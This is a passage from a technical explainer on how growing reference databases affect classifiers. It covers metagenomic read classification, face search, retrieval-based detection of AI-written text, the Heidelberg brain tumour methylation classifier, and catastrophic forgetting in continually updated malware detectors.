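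Nyström-Persson and colleagues instead fit the database to the sample. Their program, Slacken, classifies all the reads with a large library, builds a small database from the species that received enough reads, and classifies the reads again. Removing relatives that are absent from the sample allows the k-mers they shared to be assigned to a species again. With a cutoff of 100 reads, Slacken reduced a library of about 92,000 species and other groups to 256 species for a set of samples full of closely related strains. The share of reads classified to the species level rose 3.5-fold in those samples and 2.2-fold in samples simulated from known genomes. Wrong classifications increased by no more than about 0.6% of reads on average.

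The method still depends on the first, large database. If an organism is missing from it, that database can often still place the organism's reads in the right genus, but the small one may no longer contain the relatives needed to do so, leaving the reads unclassified. When the researchers started from a smaller first database that lacked many of the test organisms, up to 2–3% more reads went unclassified. The cutoff can also exclude a rare pathogen. A species that receives 50 reads in the first round would not pass a cutoff of 100, and crowding makes this more likely by holding some of its reads at the genus level.

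### Chance matches in face searches

A growing database would cause false matches even if none of its entries were related. Suppose a border agency compares a traveller's photo with N stored faces, none of them the traveller's, and each comparison has a probability f of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all of them correctly find no match is (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false match is

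1 − (1 − f)^N.

If f = 10⁻⁸, or one false match in 100 million comparisons, about 1% of such searches produce a false match with a million stored faces, and 63% do with 100 million. While N·f is small, the false positive rate is close to N·f, so doubling the database roughly doubles the rate. To keep it at 1% with 100 million faces, the agency would have to reduce f to about 10⁻¹⁰ by requiring a closer resemblance, and the system would then miss more of the people it should find.

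The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, gives this formula in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022). Real comparisons are not independent, and some faces produce far more false matches than others. If a tenth of travellers had a false match probability of 10⁻⁷ and the rest had none, the average would still be 10⁻⁸. But with 100 million stored faces, about 10% of searches would return a false match, instead of the 63% the formula gives, because the false matches would be concentrated in that tenth of travellers.

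A traveller's risk of a false match also depends on who is in the database. In the extreme case where false matches occur only between people of the same demographic group, enrolling more people raises a traveller's risk only if they belong to that traveller's group. NIST also notes that a significant minority of search algorithms don't follow the formula. Some adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the database grows.

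NIST's measurements show that finding the right person in a larger database is a smaller problem than rejecting everyone else. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), algorithms searched police photographs and returned the 50 most similar people, as they would for an investigator who checks every candidate. When the database grew from 640,000 to 12 million people, the share of searches that missed the right person rose from 0.08% to 0.09% for one leading algorithm and from 0.04% to 0.06% for another. Such a search returns 50 candidates even if the person isn't in the database, so the investigator has to reject them all.

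An automatic system needs a threshold, and misses are far more common with one. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports results for a database of 12 million people when at most one in 1,000 searches for someone not in the database may raise a false alarm. The two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found, and the other leading ones missed more than 8%. Even a limit of one false alarm in 400 searches requires a false match probability of about one in 5 billion per comparison. Raising the threshold beyond that point loses more and more correct matches, because twins and lookalikes can score higher than two photos of the same person taken years apart.

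In databases of up to 12 million people, size affected misses less than up to 18 years of ageing did. The newest algorithms are probably more accurate than those of 2021, but NIST's largest test still uses a database of 12 million people, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells face recognition.

### Searching a store of AI-written text

The company behind a language model can search a record of everything the model has produced to check whether the model wrote a given text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a way to catch text that someone has reworded to get past trained detectors. The system compares the text with every stored output and flags it as the model's own if the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold.

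Only the model's owner can run such a search, and it can't cover open models that people run on their own computers. The record also creates a privacy risk because it contains the model's answers to every user. Short texts are difficult to detect because they resemble too many entries. With two million stored outputs, the system caught fewer than a quarter of reworded texts that were 20 words long, and detection improved with length up to about 50 words. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of rewording cut detection accuracy by 75%, though the text may have lost its original meaning by then.

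Adding an entry to the database can raise a text's highest similarity score but never lower it, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. As the database grows, the operator therefore has to raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate constant, and some reworded AI texts then fall below it. Krishna and colleagues measured this drop in detection with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. They used outputs from a model trained to continue either books or Wikipedia articles, and searched for reworded copies of 2,000 of them.

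| Stored outputs | Reworded book text detected | Reworded Wikipedia text detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

The paper describes the loss as slight, which is fair for books but understates the loss for Wikipedia, where the share of missed texts doubled. A service that answers millions of requests a day would produce fifteen million outputs in a few days. The detection rate for Wikipedia fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time the database doubled. If that continued, the rate would be down to about 65% at a billion entries, although two measurements are weak evidence for such a forecast.

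A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the kind of entry matters more than the number. The researchers stored 3,000 answers from one model and tried to detect heavily reworded versions of them. A search method that scores shared words detected 97.8%. Adding 43,000 unrelated chatbot responses to the database lowered this to 97.5%, while adding 6,000 answers that two other models had given to the same questions lowered it to 95.2%. With a search method that compares meaning, detection fell from 87.7% to 84.8% when the unrelated responses were added, and to 75.4% when the answers to the same questions were added.

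## Adding new classes: the Heidelberg brain tumour classifier

Kraken's answers became vaguer as its database filled with related species. The Heidelberg classifier, which hospitals use to help diagnose brain and spinal cord tumours, improved even though many of its new classes were closely related. Between versions 11 and 12.8, its developers expanded the reference database from 2,801 samples to 7,495 and the number of classes from 91 to 184. They chose the new samples carefully and fully retrained the model.

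### From a tumour sample to a score

Pathologists have traditionally identified brain tumours under the microscope, and they often disagree about difficult cases. DNA methylation gives them a second source of evidence. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA. The pattern of tags depends partly on the kind of cell the tumour grew from and partly on changes as it developed, so tumours of the same type have similar patterns. A laboratory measures the pattern with an array, a chip that gives each of hundreds of thousands of DNA sites a value from 0 (untagged) to 1 (fully tagged). These values make up the tumour's methylation profile.

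Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, describe how they trained version 12.8:

1. They selected the 10,000 sites that were most useful for telling the classes apart.
2. They trained a random forest on those sites. Each tree learned from equal numbers of samples per class, which kept common tumours from outweighing rare ones.
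3. They fitted a second model to turn the trees' votes into probabilities. With 184 classes to choose from, the right class can win with a small share of the votes, so the share alone would understate how certain the answer is.

These probabilities, called calibrated scores, add up to 1 across all the classes. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (2018), which describes version 11, proposes accepting a result only if one class scores at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for the other 90 classes combined. A low score may mean that the tumour's type has no class yet or that the sample contained too much healthy tissue.

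### Finding the missing classes

The developers put the classifier on a public website in 2016. Hospitals could upload a profile, receive a report, and agree to share the data for further development. By October 2024 the site had analysed over 160,000 profiles.

Many of the collected profiles fitted none of version 11's classes. To find out why, the developers regularly plotted the profiles with t-SNE and UMAP, which place similar profiles close together on a map without using labels. When unclassifiable tumours formed their own cluster, they might belong to an unrecognised type, so the developers looked for other evidence, such as gene sequencing, tissue staining and patients' records. The tumours in one such cluster had typically lost a copy of chromosome 14. The World Health Organization (WHO) included this type in its 2021 classification of brain tumours.

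An international group of neuropathologists reviewed the proposed classes, and each class received a grade for the evidence behind it. The top grade means the class is identical to a WHO tumour type, and the bottom grade means a cluster is the only evidence for it. The developers then trained a new version of the classifier on the revised reference set.

Roughly one in 200 of the profiles that users had uploaded went into that set. They made up some 820 of its 7,495 samples, or about 11%. The uploads were more useful for showing which tumour types were missing. Another 19% of the samples came from version 11's reference set. The remaining 70% were diagnostic cases that the developers added to classes with few samples, or tumours from partner institutions, often of well-studied types.

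The 19% amounts to about 1,420 samples, so the developers kept only about half of version 11's 2,801. They removed about 1,380 samples and added about 6,070. Sill and colleagues list quality criteria for the new set, such as a reliable signal from at least 90% of an array's probes, but they don't say how many old samples failed these criteria or whether they dropped some for other reasons.

All 184 classes had examples in the new training set, unlike the updates in Asadi and colleagues' malware experiment, which contained only new families.

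### Accuracy and broader answers

Sill and colleagues tested version 12.8 by cross-validation. They divided the reference set into five parts, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. It assigned 95% of the samples to the correct subclass.

The classifier did worse than that average on some subclasses. The study reports each subclass's balanced accuracy, which is the mean of two rates: the share of the subclass's tumours that the classifier recognises, and the share of all other tumours that it correctly excludes. Balanced accuracy was above 0.9 for 175 subclasses and above 0.75 for the other nine. With so many subclasses, the second rate is close to 100%, so a balanced accuracy of 0.9 means that the classifier recognises about 80% of a subclass's tumours, and 0.75 means about half.

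The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, so a perfect score is 0. If the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 when the tumour belongs to that class and 0.81 when it doesn't. Version 12.8 had a Brier score of 0.028, and Sill and colleagues report that its probabilities were more accurate than version 11's.

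These results come from carefully selected samples that all belong to a known class, which is an easier test than a hospital's daily cases. They are also partly circular, because the developers had found many of the classes by clustering methylation profiles and then tested whether a classifier could recover those classes from the same kind of data. High accuracy shows that the clusters are distinct, but not that they are different diseases.

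Patients' outcomes provide separate evidence. In a German study of childhood brain tumours, some tumours looked high-grade (fast-growing) under the microscope but had low-grade methylation profiles, and patients with these tumours did better over the next two and a half years. There is less evidence for the finest divisions. Sill and colleagues show different survival curves for subclasses of ependymoma, a tumour of the brain and spinal cord, but they had only 80 patients across 15 subclasses, and some subclasses had just two.

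Most of the classifier's errors were between closely related subclasses, such as those of posterior fossa group A ependymoma, which grows in the lower back part of the skull. For most subclasses, the distinction does not yet affect treatment. The developers therefore grouped the 184 subclasses into classes, families and superfamilies, each scored by adding up the scores of its subclasses. If a tumour scores 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 for three subclasses of group A, none reaches 0.9, but the family scores 0.95, so the pathologist can rely on the family and leave the subclass open.

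Without this hierarchy, adding subclasses could have made the classifier less useful. Splitting a class divides its probability among the new subclasses, so each is less likely to reach the 0.9 threshold. Sill and colleagues recommend applying that threshold at the family level. They also calculated the threshold for each subclass that best balanced missed cases against false positives. The highest was 0.77, so 0.9 is cautious.

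In an outside test, the classifier reached a high score more often when it gave broader answers. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, ran version 12.8 on 75 childhood brain tumours from a hospital in Qatar. The score reached 0.9 for 59% of the tumours at the subclass level and for 79% at the superfamily level. Some of this gain is of limited use, because a superfamily such as "ependymal tumours" contains types with very different prognoses. In four of the 75 cases, the hospital's full review rejected a high-scoring label and kept the pathologist's original diagnosis.

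### Did version 12.8 improve on version 11?

Sill and colleagues compared the two versions on 97,213 samples, including only those that version 12.8 had scored at 0.7 or more. Version 12.8 therefore reached that score on 100% of them, while version 11 reached it on 79,749, or 82%. Any tumour that version 11 could classify and version 12.8 could not would be among the more than 60,000 other profiles in the database, so the comparison can reveal gains but no losses. The samples also included version 12.8's own training data, and a high score doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells the classifier.

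The gains included established tumour types as well as new ones. About a quarter of the roughly 17,500 samples that only version 12.8 classified were glioblastomas or astrocytomas of long-established kinds. More reference samples and better-defined classes probably both contributed, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

The best evidence comes from tumours not selected by score. Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues (2022), in *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, studied 240 children diagnosed in Sweden from 2017 to 2020. They ran version 11 and version 12.5, an earlier release of the 184-class model, and accepted scores of 0.84 or more.

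| Result | Version 11 | Version 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 187 (78%) | 208 (87%) |
| Agreed with the pathologist's diagnosis | 165 (69%) | 185 (77%) |
| Gave a different diagnosis | 14 (6%) | 18 (8%) |
| Identified only normal brain tissue | 8 (3%) | 5 (2%) |

Version 12.5 gave 21 more confident answers than version 11, and the share of confident answers that agreed with the pathologist was almost the same (89%, compared with 88%). The disagreements aren't necessarily the classifier's errors, because when another pathologist re-examined version 11's 14 disagreements without knowing either result, the new diagnosis supported the classifier every time. Nobody did the same for the disagreements that were new in version 12.5.

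The study may understate the benefit of the new classes, because it left out ten germ cell tumours for which version 11 had no class. It is not fully independent, because one author also helped develop the classifier and holds a patent on the method. Still, it is good evidence that the classifier improved.

The benefit was much smaller for the tumours that scored lowest in version 11. In *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024) examined 1,481 patients in Hamburg, 69 of whom had tumours that scored below 0.3 for every class in version 11. Version 12.8 suggested a class for 46 of the 69, but only six scored above 0.84. This result is even more disappointing because the comparison also favours the new version, as it includes only tumours that version 11 failed to classify.

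The samples themselves were part of the problem. Those that version 11 could not classify tended to contain less tumour tissue, and more of them came from patients who had already had radiotherapy. Adding reference samples of untreated tumours would do little to help classify them. *Limitations of DNA Methylation Profiling in High-Grade Gliomas*, a 2025 case series, reports that 8% to 15% of tumours remain unclassifiable even after the updates.

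Missing classes explain some of the other failures. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors*, compared versions 11 and 12.5 on 193 tumours in Seoul, chosen for being hard to diagnose. The result changed for 98 of them. Of these 98, version 12.5 gave 47 a confident answer that fitted the other evidence, including 17 in newly added subtypes. It gave five a wrong answer and classified two as normal tissue.

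The same team built its own classifier from version 11's reference data, adding an "unknown" class for tumours that fit none of the 91 existing classes. The classifier put 105 of the 193 tumours in that class. Version 12.5 placed 27 of those in new classes with scores above 0.87, while 31 scored low in both Heidelberg versions. Recognising that a tumour fits no existing class can therefore be useful even before a suitable class exists.

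An update can also change a diagnosis even when the tumour has not changed. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*, a 2026 review, recommends that reports include the classifier's version, because a different result on reanalysis may only reflect classes being added or split.

### Limits to further growth

The number of newly identified classes rose steadily for years and has levelled off. Sill and colleagues also looked at 14 subclasses with at most 50 known cases each. They estimate that, at 1,236 new tumours a month, finding ten more cases of a given subclass would take an average of 2.9 years, or about 4,300 tumours per case. Most new samples repeat what the database already covers, as with the learning curves for rare malware families.

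They conclude that few entirely new, clearly distinct types are likely to remain undiscovered. This is plausible for types about as common as those 14. But a type ten times rarer would take 29 years to produce ten cases at the same rate, and might never form a visible cluster. The database also contains few samples from low- and middle-income countries, partly because the arrays are expensive, so types that are more common there could still be missing.

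The classifier also depends on one manufacturer's arrays. The reference samples come from three generations of these arrays, and keeping results compatible with each new generation has taken considerable work. For version 12.8, the developers used only the sites that all three generations could read and corrected for differences between the arrays. Moosa and colleagues found that the newest array detected more sites than its predecessor but gave no better scores, since the classifier doesn't use the additional sites.

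Training a different model on the same reference samples can reduce this dependence. *Prospective, multicenter validation of a platform for rapid molecular profiling* (2025) describes MNP-Flex, a 184-class model that accepts profiles from different measuring technologies. With confidence thresholds suitable for clinical use, it was 99.2% accurate across more than 78,000 samples measured with five technologies.

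## Catastrophic forgetting and the methods that limit it

The Heidelberg developers trained each version of their classifier from scratch on examples of every class, so the new version did not have to preserve anything the old one had learned. A detector updated incrementally has to retain what it learned earlier, and its accuracy on old cases can collapse even if the network has ample capacity for both old and new cases.

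Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. After one round of this training, the network no longer answered the old sums properly. Even its answers to 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, got worse. In a second experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when it trained on both at once, but forgot the first list when it trained on them one after the other. Changing the network's size and learning rate did not solve the problem.

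### Forgetting with two weights

A detector with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a program is compressed and 0 if it isn't, and x₂ is 1 if the program contacts an unknown server and 0 if it doesn't. The detector computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels the program malicious if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative.

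The old training example is a malicious program with both features, so its input is (1, 1) and its target score is 1. Both weights start at zero, and training raises them equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5), which gives the program a score of 1.

The next batch contains one harmless program that is compressed but contacts no server. Its input is (1, 0) and its target is −1, but the detector gives it 0.5. Each training step changes the weights by

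−η · (score − target) · x,

where η is a small step size. The second feature of the new program is 0, so only w₁ moves, and it falls until the weights are (−1, 0.5). The new program now has the right score. The old one scores −0.5, so the detector calls a piece of malware harmless that it used to catch.

The weights (−1, 2) would have given both programs their exact targets, so the model had enough capacity to fit both. Training on the new program alone cannot reach these weights, because fitting that program does not raise w₂.

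Under the same rule, a step on the new input changes the old input's score by −η · (score − target) · (x_old · x_new), where the last term multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds up the results. If the inputs share no features, this term is zero and the old score does not change. If they overlap and need corrections in the same direction, the update improves the old answer as well. Forgetting occurs when they overlap and need opposite corrections, as here. In a neural network, the effect depends roughly on the overlap in the internal activity that the two inputs cause, and there is usually some, since each weight contributes to many answers.

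### Why adding classes is harder

A batch of new malware families contains no examples of the old ones, so nothing in it prevents the network from becoming biased towards the new families when it trains on that batch.

A network that sorts files into families has one output per family, and softmax converts these outputs to probabilities that add up to 1. When the network trains on a file, each step raises the output of the correct family and lowers all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. When the network trains only on new families, an old family is never the correct answer, so every step lowers its output. Much of this drop can occur through the output layer's bias terms, constants added to each output regardless of what the file contains.

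Part of what looks like lost knowledge is a bias towards recent classes. Suppose that for a file from an old family, the network outputs 2 for that family and 0 for a new one, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. If training adds 3 to the new family's output for every file, the probabilities become 27% and 73%, and the network chooses the wrong family. It still extracts the evidence for the old family, so subtracting 3 from the new family's output would restore the right answer.

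Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, measured how severe forgetting can be. In a setup that Asadi and colleagues later reused, a network started with 50 EMBER families and learned another 50 in ten groups of five. When it was updated on only the new families, accuracy averaged 26.6% over the eleven stages and fell as low as 9.2%. With full retraining, accuracy averaged 87.7%.

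The low figures are almost exactly what total forgetting would produce. If each group counts equally in the score, a network that recognises only the latest group gets 100% at the first stage, 50% at the second and 9.1% at the eleventh, for an average of 27.5% over all eleven stages. Their other dataset, Drebin, is a collection of Android malware that they divided into five groups of families. The same calculation for Drebin gives an average of 45.7% and a minimum of 20%, and they measured 45.3% and 19.7%.

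In a separate test on EMBER, they told the network which group of five families each file belonged to, so it only had to choose among those five. Updating on new data alone gave 75.7% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for full retraining. Choosing among five families is easier than choosing among 100, but guessing would have scored only 20%. The network had evidently kept much of what distinguishes the families within a group but failed at comparing old groups with new ones.

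### Measuring the loss

The standard measure of forgetting compares the latest version of a model with the best earlier one. With R(i, j) from the accuracy table and T for the latest version, the forgetting for period j is

F(j) = max R(i, j) over all i < T, minus R(T, j),

and the overall figure is the average over all periods before the last. In the invented accuracy table, January lost 11 points and February 5, so forgetting is 8 points, the same size as the backward transfer. The two agree because each month's best version was the one that had just trained on it. They differ if a later version did better still before the loss set in. He, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *RETROFIT*, express the same comparison as a ratio, dividing the final score on each period by the best one.

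An average measure of forgetting can hide losses on particular classes. Asadi and colleagues define forgetting as the size of a negative backward transfer, so it is zero whenever gains on some old classes outweigh losses on others. They report zero forgetting for their method on Android malware families, but the method may still have become worse at recognising some of them. A model can also start to misclassify individual cases it previously got right (negative flips) while the average stays the same.

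A low forgetting score can also be a bad sign, because a detector that learns nothing from a new batch forgets nothing. The score therefore means little without the detector's accuracy on the new data.

### Replay

Replay is the most direct remedy. Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, in *EARL*, give the usual form of the training objective:

average loss on the new batch + average loss on the stored examples.

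For the two-weight detector, the sum of the squared errors on the new and old programs is (w₁ + 1)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². As soon as w₁ falls, the old program's score drops below 1, and training on it pushes both weights up. Training on the new program pushes w₁ back down but doesn't affect w₂, which keeps rising until the weights reach (−1, 2) and both programs' scores match their targets.

One stored example was enough here because there was only one to remember. A real detector has to choose which of its old examples to replay, and there are several ways of doing so:

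- Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. If the memory holds m examples, the n-th to arrive enters with probability m/n and displaces a random one. Common families then take up most of the space.
- iCaRL, a method from 2017, divides the memory equally among the classes and keeps the examples closest to each class's average.
- Maximally interfered retrieval tries out a training step on the new data, measures which stored examples it would harm most, and replays those.
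- MADAR, which Rahman and colleagues designed for malware, picks typical and unusual files from each family in equal numbers. They chose this mix because many EMBER families form several separate clusters, and examples near the average would represent only some of them.

MADAR finds the unusual files with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. Unusual files take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical files do.

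Replay needs access to old data, and He and colleagues point out that confidentiality and retention rules often restrict the storage and reuse of malware samples and proprietary programs. Replay also repeats any mistakes in the memory, because a mislabeled example is reused in one update after another. Generative replay avoids storing real files by training a second network to imitate them, but the quality of the imitations is limited by that network.

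### Protecting the old model without old data

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), makes important weights harder to change. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

loss(w) = loss_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

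In the two-weight detector, the old program had both features, so both weights are equally important. If λFᵢ/2 is 1 for each, training minimises

(w₁ + 1)² + (w₁ − 0.5)² + (w₂ − 0.5)².

The weight w₂ stays at 0.5, and w₁ stops halfway between its old value and the one that suits the new program. The resulting weights, (−0.25, 0.5), give the old program a score of 0.25 and the new one −0.25. Both scores are on the correct side of zero, but each is 0.75 away from its target. If λ were less than half as large, the detector would classify the old malware as harmless, and if λ were more than twice as large, it would still classify the new program as malicious. A company that has kept no old examples cannot test directly for the first error.

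EWC misses the better solution because its penalty treats each weight separately. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes from the old weights, the real error on the old program is (d₁ + d₂)², or d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂. The penalty omits the last term, so lowering w₁ by 1.5 and raising w₂ by 1.5 incurs a penalty of 4.5, even though the old score would not change. Including the products would fix this small example, but a network with a million weights has about 500 billion of them.

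Distillation preserves the old model's outputs rather than its weights. The developer keeps a copy of the old model, runs it on the new inputs, and trains the new version to match both its scores and the labels. For the new program, the old model's score is 0.5 and the label is −1. If the two are weighted equally, the new version's score settles at −0.25, and the weights are again (−0.25, 0.5). Distillation works better if the new batch includes inputs that resemble old ones. If the batch had also included a file with both features, training to match the old model's score of 1 for that file would have helped preserve the old output.

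RETROFIT, the method of He and colleagues, is more selective. It follows the old model only on examples where that model is confident of the correct label, and otherwise follows a version trained on the new data. It also restricts each weight update to a small set of directions, so the update is less likely to interfere with earlier learning.

A third approach, Asadi and colleagues' FreeMOCA, trains on the new data without any protection against forgetting, then takes a weighted average of the old and new weights, layer by layer. Layers that changed a lot move further back towards their old values. Averaging makes sense only because each version starts from the previous one's weights (a warm start), so each weight still plays a similar role in both. In the two-weight detector, an equal average of (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) is again (−0.25, 0.5).

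All three methods leave w₂ at 0.5 because only the old program could show that w₂ has to rise, and that program is no longer available.

### Separate parameters and frozen features

Another way to prevent overwriting is to give each task its own weights. The two-weight detector could keep (0.5, 0.5) for old programs and learn a second set, (−1, 0), for new ones. Each set gives its own program exactly the right score, but the detector must use the right set for each file. With the old set, the new harmless program still scores 0.5 and counts as malware. A hospital may know which scanner produced an image, but suspicious files aren't labeled with the period they belong to.

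Some versions avoid this by adding small modules, called adapters, to a shared network. In He and colleagues' tests on Android malware, the adapter method retained more than the four other existing methods. However, training took about 56% longer than plain updating and needed 75% more graphics memory. Rahman and colleagues left growing networks out of their 2022 comparison because the memory they need increases with every task.

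Freezing the pretrained encoder, as in a matching classifier, and training only a simple classifier on top of it prevents catastrophic forgetting. If that classifier stores one prototype (average vector) per class, adding a class adds a prototype and leaves the others unchanged. Such a classifier also has no output layer that could become biased towards recent classes.

A linear classifier on frozen features can even match full retraining exactly without storing any examples. With squared errors, the best weights solve the equation A·w = b, where A is the sum of x·xᵀ over all examples and b is the sum of each input multiplied by its target. A new example simply adds its own terms to both sums, so the order of arrival makes no difference. For the two programs above,

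A = [2 1; 1 1] and b = (0, 1),

and the solution is (−1, 2). The matrix A has as many rows and columns as there are features, so for EMBER's 2,381 features it takes up the same space as 2,381 stored files.

The drawback is that the features never improve. If the pretrained network's features don't capture what distinguishes a new family from an old one, no classifier that uses them can tell the two apart.

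### Comparisons on equal terms

Published methods often differ in how many old examples they keep and how long they train, which makes their results hard to compare. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested how much this mattered with a deliberately crude method, *GDumb*. It fills a fixed memory with a balanced selection of the examples seen so far and, whenever a model is needed, trains one from scratch on that memory alone. GDumb beat many specialised methods in the settings used in their own papers, so those methods had learned less from their stored examples than ordinary training would have.

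In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Prabhu and colleagues allowed plenty of storage but limited the computation for each update. On large image collections, none of the established methods beat plain replay of randomly chosen old examples.

More recent work on text had similar results. Abrahamyan and Kumar (2026), in *A Comparative Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation in Sequential Task Adaptation*, trained three kinds of network to sort short user requests into 150 types, introducing the types in ten successive groups. They tried replay, distillation and separate parameters, alone and in every combination. Replay was the most reliable single method, and the combinations that included it ended with backward transfer close to zero or slightly positive. Some of these combinations did better than training on all the data at once.

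Starting from a pretrained model does not make the older methods for limiting forgetting work. He et al. fine-tuned CodeT5, a language model pretrained on code, to write short descriptions of program functions. This is not a detection task, but it also involves training on new data in stages. The model trained first on code with all its names intact, then on code with placeholder names, and finally on "stripped" code, which is the hardest to interpret. On the stripped code, four existing methods all scored below plain fine-tuning. RETROFIT scored 15.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 13.26 for training on all three kinds together. One possible reason is that stripped functions made up only about 14,000 of the 215,000 examples, so joint training concentrated on the easier code.

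### How close malware detectors come to full retraining

Methods that store no old data do little to limit forgetting when a network classifies Windows files as malicious or benign. Rahman and colleagues (2022) updated a network on twelve monthly batches of EMBER. Average accuracy was 93.1% when they trained on new data alone and 95.9% when they retrained on all the data so far. EWC reached 92.8%, distillation 93.2%, and the best generative method 93.4%.

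Replaying real files worked much better. In a second set of runs, they replayed a random share of all the old data at each update. Accuracy was 93.9% when they replayed 1%, 95.0% at 20% and 95.4% at 50%, compared with 96.4% for full retraining. Replaying 20% took about half as much training as full retraining. Even 1% helped because the old data was soon several times larger than each new batch.

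MADAR compares ways of choosing the old files. The table shows average accuracy on the harder task of identifying which of EMBER's 100 families a file belongs to, using the version of MADAR that gives each family an equal share. Training on new data alone gave 26.5% accuracy on this task, and full retraining gave 86.5%.

| Old files replayed per update | iCaRL | Random choice | MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
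| 100 | 53.9% | 51.9% | 66.4% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 10,000 | 64.6% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 20,000 | 66.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Careful selection helps a lot when the company can replay only one or two old files per family, but very little when it can replay 200. In the two-class task with 200,000 old files, MADAR reached 96.0% and random selection 95.9%, compared with 96.4% for full retraining. For 100 Android families, MADAR reached 91.5% with 20,000 old files, 2.7 points below full retraining.

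The comparison with iCaRL is less fair than it looks because MADAR and random choice select from all the files collected so far, while iCaRL is designed to keep only the examples it has already selected. For MADAR and random choice, the limit applies to the files used for training, not to the files stored. A company that has to delete its old files should therefore not expect to match MADAR's results.

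Another result in the same tests is probably misleading. Experience replay, an established method, scored 80.6% on the two-class task with 1,000 old files and only 70.0% with 400,000, far below the 93.1% for no replay. It differs little in principle from random replay, which improved steadily with more files, so the researchers' setup is the more likely cause.

FreeMOCA limits forgetting without storing old files. Asadi and colleagues report 66.3% accuracy on EMBER's 100 families, compared with 88.5% for full retraining, and 66.1% on 100 Android families, compared with 86.1%. The method keeps one old copy of the network, which takes up about 16 MB and does not grow. The closest competitor on EMBER scored 64.1%, but FreeMOCA's accuracy varied between 64% and 69% depending on the random starting point, so its lead is uncertain.

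FreeMOCA's backward transfer on EMBER was only −0.6 points, which suggests that most of the remaining 22-point gap comes from families it never learned well rather than families it forgot. This is an expected drawback of pulling the weights back after every update. MADAR got about the same accuracy on the same families by replaying 100 old files, although the two studies used different networks. In the two-class task, FreeMOCA reached at most 93.6%, compared with 92.1% for training on new data alone and 96.5% for full retraining.

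Forgetting was much worse over years than over months. He and colleagues started with a detector trained on Android apps from 2014 and updated it once a year. The table gives F1 scores after the 2018 update.

| Method | Apps from 2014–2017 | Apps from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates since 2014 | 0.759 | 0.425 |
| New data only | 0.656 | 0.942 |
| Distillation | 0.656 | 0.919 |
| Adapters | 0.746 | 0.945 |
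| RETROFIT | 0.877 | 0.940 |
| Full retraining | 0.943 | 0.938 |

By 2018, the detector updated only on new data was worse on the earlier apps than one left unchanged since 2014. Distillation did not help. RETROFIT recovered about three quarters of the loss, by far the best result here for a method that uses no old data. Full retraining still did better on old apps and was only slightly worse on new ones. He et al. attribute its slight disadvantage in 2018 to having to fit all the years with a single model.

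The choice of measure explains part of the contrast with EMBER. About 10% of the Android apps were malicious, so a detector that missed a third of the malicious apps and raised no false alarms would have an accuracy of nearly 97% but an F1 score of only 0.80. The EMBER figures are also averages over all versions of the detector, while the table above covers only the last one.

Forgetting doesn't always occur. In an appendix to *ADAPT* (2025), Alam, Piplai and Rastogi tested detectors that had been updated monthly, partly on their own predictions. They ran the final versions on the first twelve test months and compared the results with the detectors' scores from when each month was new. On Drebin, a dataset of Android apps, both a neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did worse than their earlier versions. On APIGraph, another Android dataset, the final neural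 network did better.

Differences between the datasets may explain the contrasting results. APIGraph describes apps with a more compact set of features, and its apps changed less over time, so later training was more likely to change the weights in ways that also suited the early months. The losses on Drebin are more striking than the gain on APIGraph because the final network had the chance to train on those months, while the earlier versions it was compared with did not.

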